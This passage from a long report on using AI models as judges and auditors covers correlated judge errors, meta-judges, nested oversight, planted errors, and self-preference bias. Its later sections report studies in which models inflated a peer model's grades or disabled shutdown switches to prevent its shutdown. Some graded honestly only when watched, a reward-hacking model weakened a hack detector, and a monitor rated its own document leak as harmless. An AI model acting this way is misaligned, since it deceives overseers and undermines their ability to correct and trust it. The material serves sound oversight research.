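- It treats the outputs of the agent and of its tools as interchangeable claims.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- It lets claims generated by a model influence which claims it treats as established.

Suppose one model makes a claim, and the program asks a second model about it and records the answer as an observation that raises the claim's standing. Romanchuk and Bondar consider this circular because the claim gains standing from another claim of the same type. They argue that even a perfect second model would not remove the circularity, because it would still produce claims and not observations.

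The bookkeeping error they describe does happen. Rajan's repair loop, for example, counted a judge's endorsement of a new test as evidence that the test worked. Romanchuk and Bondar sensibly suggest labeling each tool by whether it observes, computes or generates. They say their theorem no longer applies to a program that does this and keeps generated claims out of its observations.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is less convincing as a case against judges in general. Whether testimony is circular depends on where it comes from, but their theorem is stated only in terms of its type. A second witness to a car accident gives circular support only if she got her account from the first. Likewise, a judge that reads only the policy's description of its program is much closer to the circle they describe than a judge that reads the program itself.

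They also accept observations from sensors. Sensors make errors too, and people trust them because somebody has calibrated them. If calibration is enough for a sensor, it is hard to see why the verdict of a judge with a measured error rate should not count as evidence, provided the auditor takes that error rate into account and does not treat the verdict as fact.

### How thermometers became reliable

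Calibration appears to have a regress of its own, since checking a thermometer seems to require a better one. In *Inventing Temperature*, Chang (2004) examines how scientists came to measure the accuracy of thermometers without relying circularly on the thermometers themselves.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standards. NYU's lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* explain that the solution was to find fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was one candidate, but without a thermometer it was hard to be sure that water always boils at the same temperature, and under some conditions it doesn't.

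Scientists started with touch, since people can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice. That is enough to test a thermoscope, a device that shows whether something is getting hotter or colder but gives no number. Once thermoscopes had matched touch in the obvious cases, scientists could use them to settle less obvious ones and even to correct touch. When someone moves one hand from cold water and the other from hot water into the same lukewarm water, the hands feel two different temperatures, but a thermoscope shows one. Scientists could then use thermoscopes to find which events were steady enough in temperature to serve as fixed points for a numerical scale. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, a process in which each standard starts out relying on a cruder one and later corrects it.

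Fixed points do not settle the readings between them. The lecture notes from NYU compare mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, a scientist would apparently need to know the temperature already. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better, and he preferred them. His test could rule out a type of thermometer but could not prove that the surviving type was correct.

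An auditor can build trust in a judge in a similar way, starting with cases people find obvious and moving to harder ones. The judge can also expose faults in the answer key, as Rajan's reviewer did with patches that followed the bug report more closely than the reference solution.

The comparison has limits, though. Boiling water doesn't change in response to the thermometer, but a policy changes in response to its judge, so the judge's calibration can go out of date within one training run. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity with simple laws, while the quality of a legal memo may be several things, which two good lawyers may weigh differently.

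### Fewer errors without certainty

The regress argument shows at most that a chain of judges cannot give certainty. Auditors usually want only to reduce the number of errors. Suppose a judge is wrong on 8% of items, and a second judge with the same error rate reviews the same items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of items. With a third such judge, all three are wrong on about 0.05%. These figures depend on that independence and on the later judges' questions being no harder than the first judge's.

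Judging becomes simpler as a chain of monitors gets longer, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. A policy may have to write a long essay, while a judge that compares two essays only has to answer "the first", "the second" or "a tie". This gives some reason to expect the questions to get easier, but having fewer possible answers does not make the right one easier to find.

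In the median task, the second judge's job is easier if the first judge objected to the program than if it approved it. If the first judge objected and cited [1,2,3,4], the second only has to work out the median of that list. If the first judge approved the program, the second has to search for a list on which the program fails, just as the first did.

Several proposals for supervising strong models with weaker ones try to get around this by producing more objections. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists debate and self-critique among them. In debate, two models argue opposing sides, so each has a reason to find flaws in the other's case and show them to the judge. The same paper describes recursive reward modeling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and successively more capable reward models help train more powerful systems. The quality of each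 level depends on the level before it.

### Judges of judges

Some systems add a meta-judge, a model that assesses another judge's verdict. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work. A meta-judge typically receives the prompt, the answer, and the first judge's score and explanation. It may then score the judgment, pick the best of several judgments, or write a new one.

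The survey reports some gains. In one system, several models score each judgment and discard those below a threshold, which raised precision by more than 15% on a benchmark for judges. This is a reasonable way to reduce errors, but the discarded cases still need to be judged another way, and the study used only 350 judgments. In another system, one small model acts in turn as writer, judge and meta-judge, and trains on its own preferences. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 20.6% to 29.1%, although Arena-Hard itself uses an LLM judge. The gains shrank in later rounds. The judge also tended to give high scores, so many answers tied at the top of the five-point scale and later improvements became hard to detect.

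Silva and colleagues conclude that layers of models judging one another have limited value, because the models have similar biases and a meta-judge mostly checks consistency rather than truth. A meta-judge receives the first judge's score and explanation, so it can check whether the explanation supports the score, but it can't check whether the score is right without redoing the first judge's work.

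### Oversight in steps

In a different kind of chain, each model oversees one only slightly stronger than itself. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. A trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted model, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer in the next step.

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between unequal players and rate the players on the Elo scale from chess. A player with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning. A player's rating in an oversight game rises in a straight line with its general ability, except at the two ends, where it is flat because models are either too weak to do the task at all or so capable that extra ability no longer helps. Engels and colleagues tested this relationship on a version of Nim, a simple game of taking objects from piles,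 and then fitted it to four more complicated games, including a debate and a game about hidden backdoors in code.

They also work out when nested oversight succeeds and how many steps give it the best chance. An invented example shows why more steps are not always better. Suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the first trusted model, and the overseer's task is easier than the opponent's by the equivalent of 300 points. The overseer wins a step with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400)), where lead is its net advantage in points at that step, and every step has to succeed.

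| Number of steps | Overseer's lead in each step | Chance of winning one step | Chance of winning all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −500 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | −100 | 36% | 13% |
| 4 | +100 | 64% | 17% |
| 8 | +200 | 76% | 11% |

Four steps work best in this example, because fewer steps leave the overseer facing an opponent that is much too strong and more steps add chances to fail. If checking were no easier than cheating, every extra step would lower the overall chance of success, because even an equally strong opponent wins half the time. Nested oversight therefore depends on checking being easier, which is true for objections in the median task but often not for approvals.

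Games also differ from audits in that researchers can find out who won. In practice, if an overseer wrongly trusts a model, that model becomes the next overseer, and there may be no sign that anything went wrong.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Two judges that make the same mistakes are barely better than one. Auditors can measure this with the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges that a panel with shared errors is worth. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, then

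effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation r is 0 if the judges err independently, and 1 if they always err on the same items. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent judges divides the variance of one judge by k, but correlated errors multiply the result by 1 + (k − 1) × r. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. If each added judge is as correlated with the others as they are with each other, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ r as k grows but never exceeds it.

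Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, on 1,000 items each labeled by 100 people. Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391 = 2.56.

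All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about one item in 25,000, given each judge's error rate. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

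Some of these errors may be due more to the items than to the judges. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, where the majority label is not the only sensible answer. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4 and 6 independent people on the same kinds of task, so people share errors too, though less than the models do.

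Kohli's judges are no longer the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Their main panel used five open models, each with two prompts. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies and each picked the better answer in 91% to 93% of the pairs.

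| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| Five open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Six strong models and five open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 5.3 |

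The strongest judges had the most correlated errors, and using models from different companies didn't prevent this. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of items, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge would then miss 60% of the first judge's errors.

Part of the correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, because good judges will all be marked wrong on the same items when the key is wrong. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the estimate for the ten open judges. But the strong judges make few errors, so a small number of wrong labels could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

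The errors of strong and weak models were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Adding five open models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% with an effective number of 1.41. Greater independence does not necessarily improve a panel if the added judges are less accurate.

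The effective number can rise even as the panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues changed the correct labels on some pairs so that a group of judges biased toward answers in a certain position would be wrong together. With 20% of the pairs changed, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the verdicts with the strongest support were right. A single average correlation can hide a bloc of judges large enough to decide the vote. To find such a bloc, an auditor needs known answers and has to check which judges fail together.

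### What disagreement proves

When judges disagree, an auditor with no answer key can still learn that at least one of them falls short of a required accuracy. Suppose two judges answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 8 of them. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 8, so they made at least 8 errors between them. At least one judge therefore made 4 or more errors and is at most 80% accurate. If the auditor requires every judge to be at least 85% accurate, at least one has failed.

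*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general alarm. The method checks every possible answer key to see whether any would let all the judges meet the required accuracy. If none would, the alarm goes off. In principle there are no false alarms, provided the questions have correct answers.

The alarm doesn't show which judge is bad. In the example, one judge could be perfect and the other 60% accurate, or both could be 80% accurate. Both could also be much worse, because shared errors don't cause disagreements. If the judges agree on all 20 questions, the alarm stays off even if every answer is wrong.

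Real judges often agree so much that the alarm would prove very little. In the study by Deshpande and colleagues, the three best judges gave the same verdict on 90.9% of rollouts. At least one judge was wrong on each of the others, but this shows only that the least accurate of the three was at most 97% accurate. Yet all the models in that study missed many hacks.

Corrada-Emmanuel's own demonstration also appears to contain a mistake. Two graders compared 25 pairs of answers and marked each pair as a win for A, a win for B, or a tie. The paper reports that no answer key would let both graders be right more than half the time on all three kinds of item. But a key with 6 wins for A, 14 wins for B and 5 ties fits the published counts. With that key, one grader could be right on 5, 10 and 5 of these and the other on 4, 14 and 3, so both would be right at least 60% of the time on every kind.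 This doesn't affect the argument for two judges and 20 questions, but anyone who uses the general method should check its output.

An auditor with an answer key can treat it as another judge. If this sets off the alarm, either the key or one of the judges is wrong, but the auditor cannot work out which by logic alone.

### Guards who watch guards

Economists have studied the same regress in institutions. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's Nobel lecture (2007), starts from a question by the Roman poet Juvenal. If every guard needs a guard, an institution needs infinitely many, or at least more than it has. But institutions enforce many rules fairly well, and Hurwicz describes several ways they do it.

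Some enforcement needs no guard, such as a device that slashes the tires of cars leaving a parking lot by the wrong exit. An executed test has a similar role in an audit. Hurwicz also describes intervenors, people who enforce rules honestly because they believe in them. Voters can remove a corrupt supervisor, which puts the people the rules protect at the top of the chain. Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle, where the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. He says this works if being watched makes the guards truthful, but anyone making the regress argument doubts that it does.

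Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that guards in a circle have indirect control over their own guards, which invites them to collude. He shows that a straight chain of monitors can also fail if the monitors care only about money and neighbors can make deals. A monitor caught making a false accusation will pay the next monitor to keep quiet unless the reward for reporting it is at least as large as the fine. But a large reward tempts monitors to invent accusations, so the fine for a false accusation must be larger still. If a false accuser escapes punishment half the time, the fine must be twice the reward, and the next monitor's reward must match that fine. Rewards therefore double at every level, and ten levels up they are about a thousand times as large. With a limited budget, no monitor in the chain investigates truthfully.

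Language models may make the same errors without colluding, and a model acting as judge may have a stake in its verdict, for instance when it grades a copy of itself.

### Planted errors

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows how to end the regress by testing the monitor on cases whose answer is already known. An earlier draft of the paper gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who has no time to check every night that the cash in the till matches the bills, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays Bob a fixed wage, he has no reason to count the money. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting.

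Ann can solve this by secretly taking some money from the till on certain nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can be sure of his wage only by counting the money. Nobody has to watch Bob, because Ann set the right answer herself and so she knows it. Rahman notes that airport security uses the same method, adding pictures of bombs to the X-ray images that inspectors see. Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks also mixes in images whose quality is already known.

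Ann has to set the payments so that Bob gains nothing by skipping the count. Suppose she takes money on 10% of nights, and counting takes Bob effort worth 1. In Rahman's formula, she pays 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 for a correct report of "no mismatch" and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 for a correct report of a mismatch. If Bob counts, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting his effort. If he reports "no mismatch" every night without counting, he also earns 1 on average, so slightly higher pay would make counting worthwhile. The less often Ann takes money, the more she has to pay Bob for correctly reporting a mismatch.

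The same weighting is useful for training a judge. Suppose 1% of the rollouts in its training data are planted hacks. A judge rewarded for accuracy can score 99% by calling everything honest. With Rahman's weighting, the same strategy earns half the reward of a judge that labels every rollout correctly.

Planted errors can measure how well a judge already in use detects errors. Zeng and colleagues could have estimated how many hacks the judge missed by planting known hacks among the passes it had called honest. Planted honest work is just as necessary, because otherwise a judge that flags everything gets a perfect score.

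Rahman's method fails if the person being watched tells the monitor which cases are planted. A language-model judge may recognize planted hacks without being told if they differ from real ones in length, style or formatting, and then do well on those alone. Planted errors also test a judge only on the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A judge's results on the fake answers used by Huang and colleagues did not reliably predict whether a policy would exploit that judge. An auditor can reduce this problem by planting hacks that the policy itself has recently produced and that a person or an executed test has confirmed.

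## Conflicts of interest when models audit models

Some of a judge's errors, such as misreading complicated programs, occur no matter who wrote the work. Others depend on the judge's relation to the work, such as whether the judge wrote it or what a bad verdict will do to the author. An auditor can separate the two kinds by keeping the work the same and changing only the relation. If the verdict changes, the relation has affected it. This test works whether or not a language model can want anything.

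A judge's errors distort comparisons between models when its error rate depends on which model wrote the solution. Suppose two models each solve 70% of a set of tasks, and one of them also judges the solutions. It passes every correct solution. If it also passes 10% of each model's wrong solutions, both models score 73%. If it instead passes 30% of its own wrong solutions and 10% of the other model's, it scores 79% and the other model still scores 73%. The panels in the previous section had a different problem. Their judges shared errors, although none had a stake in the result.

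### Rating an action just taken

Developers often ask a coding agent to review its own patch before submitting it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's rating depends on where in the conversation the patch appears. In the baseline format, the patch is part of the user's message in a fresh conversation. In the second, the patch is the model's own previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the third, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.

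The paper gives the number of models as ten but names eleven, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. One experiment used bugs from SWE-bench that a weaker model had failed to fix, and the official tests determined which patches worked. In the fresh conversation, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning a 99% chance that a randomly chosen working patch was rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one. When GPT-5 rated patches it had just written, the AUROC fell to 0.92 in the second format and 0.89 in the third. The drop came mostly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

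Other experiments measured how models judge risk. Khullar and colleagues led models to write insecure patches by planting comments in the code that posed as a maintainer's notes. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the monitor's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after it had leaked them itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. More reasoning before the answer did not consistently help.

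The bias was strongest when a model rated actions it had really taken. When the researchers pasted GPT-5's patches into a conversation as if Claude Sonnet 4 had written them, Sonnet 4's ratings kept an AUROC of 0.99 in both formats. Developers usually test a monitor on fixed examples that other models or people wrote, so a monitor could score 0.99 in testing and 0.89 in use. A developer who chose the approval threshold from the test would then let through more bad patches than planned.

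Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own answers in some way, but they do not explain how. Their tasks were short, so the size of the effect in long sessions with many steps is unknown. Their remedy is for the developer to copy the action into a new conversation and ask the model to judge it there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question in the original conversation, which can reuse the processing already done.

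### Preferring its own text

A model can still favor its own work when it judges that work in a fresh conversation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave twelve judges criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a particular test. For each judge, they measured how often it passed its own outputs on criteria those outputs failed. They divided this rate by the same rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

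On programming problems, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b, between 1.7 and 1.8 for two Claude models, and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. On a test of instruction following, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significantly different from 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and its few mistakes were mostly about its own programs.

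Favoritism may explain little of the ratio of 20. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem while writing a program, it will probably misunderstand it in the same way while checking the program, and so approve it. An auditor can't distinguish a repeated misunderstanding from favoritism using the ratio alone, but in either case GPT-5 is a poor choice for finding its own mistakes.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer answers from models in their own family. It used a larger and a smaller model from each of four open families. The larger models judged answers from the smaller ones, so no model graded its own answers. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. An answer got one point if it won in both orders, and each answer got half a point if the judge's choice changed with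 the order.

| Family that wrote the answer | Average points from the judge in the same family | Average points from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

Every model family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, when the answers' family stayed the same and only the judge changed. Comparing the points a judge gave its own family with the points it gave the others mostly reflected differences in answer quality. By that measure, Qwen looked very biased and Yi hardly biased at all, but the whole panel's votes ranked Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst.

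Much of the judges' preference for text from their own family seems to come from familiarity. On average, they gave each word fragment in that text about twice the probability. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, although they caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes it. The order of the answers mattered more than the family, and swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

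Not every study finds self-preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges favored their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models answer in situations that involve children, found no strong pattern among the frontier models it used as judges. Pombal and colleagues found a preference in medical conversations, where GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel did. However, that panel was also made up of models, so the figure is weaker evidence than the ones from programming.

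### Hiding the author

If judges respond to names, hiding the names should help. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the effect of labels using material that has no writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, repeating this 30 times, and then all ten judged the choices. Without labels, judges showed no preference for their own choices after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. Choices labeled "your own selection" scored about 4.9 on a seven-point scale, while those labeled "another language model" scored about 4.5. The true source of a choice made almost no difference to its score.

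These results fit those of Khullar and colleagues, who found that stating the author's identity usually moved ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Hiding the author's identity removes this small effect, but the author's style remains in the written answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and showing or hiding the models' names changed the bias by only about 8%.

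### Grading a colleague that might be shut down

A judge can also have a reason to favor another model's work. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), a model working for a fictional company has to evaluate a peer model. In one task, described in the replication *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, the evaluator scores 20 of the peer's answers, which are bad enough that an honest total would lead the company to shut the peer down. In another, the evaluator grades a year of financial results, and an honest grade would again lead to a shutdown. Nobody asks the evaluator to protect the peer. Company files or stored notes describe how well the two have worked together, summarized as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

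The researchers fixed the correct grade in advance, so they could recognize an inflated one. All eight models in the study protected peers in some way, and did so more often when the trust score was high. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro worked out that marking wrong answers as correct would bring the peer above the threshold, then invented elaborate technical reasons for doing so. The paper's best-known figure, "up to 99%", covers every kind of protective behavior, including disabling shutdown switches, so it is not a rate of inflated grades.

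Some evaluators graded accurately when they believed people were watching and inflated the grades when they believed nobody was. If such a judge could recognize a calibration test, an auditor who planted known errors would get accurate grades on the test and inflated ones afterward. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown. These refusals also interfere with the audit, but the auditor knows that a verdict is missing.

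The replication covered five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. For Gemini 3 Flash, some rates differed by more than 20 points from the published ones, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model with the same setup. In both studies, GPT-4.1-mini extracted the evaluators' scores from the transcripts, so these rates depend on a model's reading of the transcripts.

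The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which counts against the idea that models are especially loyal to other models. Potter and colleagues had listed several explanations, including role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. The human result fits the harm explanation well, but it doesn't rule out role-playing, since a model could be acting out a story about a threatened colleague whether that colleague is a human or an AI.

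Critics can object that the setting of such experiments is contrived, since a file that puts a trust score next to a shutdown threshold suggests a story about friendship and betrayal. Google DeepMind found that earlier results on models resisting their own shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Dawn Song, who led the Potter study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang ran a separate experiment on four models and found that they split between overriding the instructions, refusing, and complying fully.

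A judge that scores rollouts in training normally sees a task and an answer, and is not told what will happen to the model that wrote the answer. These results therefore apply more to agents that supervise other agents over a long project. Even there, a developer can reduce the risk by not telling the evaluator what depends on the grade.

### The developer as auditor

Developers have models write the tools for an audit as well as give verdicts. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to reward hack also weakened a hack detector that researchers asked it to build.

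Three months later Anthropic described a related risk in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports its tests of the model. It had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating Opus 4.6, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model doing this work could influence the system that measures it. It considered the risk insignificant in this case because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because its tests of Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of any.

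*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic admits the circularity without resolving it. The objection is fair when applied to the second reason, because some of the tests that found nothing may have run on code that Opus 4.6 had debugged. The first reason doesn't depend on those tests, but it is a general expectation about training and can't replace a check on this model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains more broadly that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives Anthropic credit for publishing so much detail but wants outside evaluators with real authority.

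This problem is easier to repair than a biased verdict because debugging leaves a record. Another engineer can read the changes and rerun the tests on the old and new code. But that review takes time, and Anthropic worries that hurried teams will accept changes they do not fully understand.

A company's employees also have a stake in audits of its models. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns models that could replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores Anthropic had used to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could do the job, though some thought it might with better supporting software. They may well have been right, but their employer wanted to release the model.

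The same stake exists in a routine audit for reward hacking, where the developer chooses the judge, writes its instructions and publishes the score. When the developers of K2-Horizon had a judge look for hacks, every hack it found lowered their own model's result. They published the lower figure, but a developer can also stop looking once the score is good enough and still report honestly on the hacks it found. A developer can also defend a narrower definition of a hack, and in the *EvilGenie* study the rate of hacks depended heavily on whether shortcuts counted.

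### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have long had to accept terms set by the developer. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its report needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive said the evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

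Anthropic admitted a METR team in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms for the evaluators at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz quotes the terms for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them in public |
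| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behavior | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Of the other three firms, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine models during training,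 mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics think these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo can speak. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The complaint about staff seems more serious, because an evaluator who doesn't know what is missing can learn it most easily from an employee OpenAI didn't select.

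Payment is another source of conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business will also evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, so Accenture still has a lot of business to protect.

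### What each remedy removes

Using a judge from another family removes the preference of a few points that judges show for their own family, and makes it less likely that the judge will repeat the author's misunderstanding. Errors that families share remain, and these were substantial even between the strongest models of three companies. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference in instruction following but did not remove it. Rival companies can also gain from finding faults in each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI could have when they tested each other's public models and published the results in August 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic nevertheless concluded that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own.

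Using outside auditors removes the developer's conflict of interest only to the extent that the developer doesn't choose, pay or restrict them. Outside auditors may also rely on models. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered much worse than a person's. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident. If auditors use the developer's own models for such work, self-preference is again a concern.

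Redactions are less harmful if readers know how much they hide. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

When anyone can rerun a published check, the interests of whoever runs it matter less because others can verify the result. But published test answers end up in the training data of later models, and Anthropic suspects that this inflated one of Opus 4.6's mathematics scores. Developers therefore keep some tests private, so only auditors with access can rerun them.

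Whoever writes a rule can also have a conflict of interest. A developer might choose a loose tolerance because its model's answers are slightly off, or leave even-length lists out of the median tests because its model fails on them. But an outsider can read the tolerance in the code, tighten it and rerun the check, or add [1,2,3,4] to the tests and see which programs fail.

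## What a trusted check settles and what it leaves open

An outsider can rerun a published check and confirm its result, but the check may still test the wrong thing. The n//2 program, for example, passes its odd-length tests no matter who reruns them. A chain of judges can end in several kinds of trusted check, and each kind tests something narrower than whether the output is good.

| Trusted check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
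|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Every other input, and whether the expected results are right |
| Answer key or reference solution | The output agrees with an answer that somebody accepted | Whether that answer is right, and whether other answers are too |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the accepted axioms | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
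| Human label | A person accepted the output | Whether other people would, and how carefully this one looked |

### Executed tests

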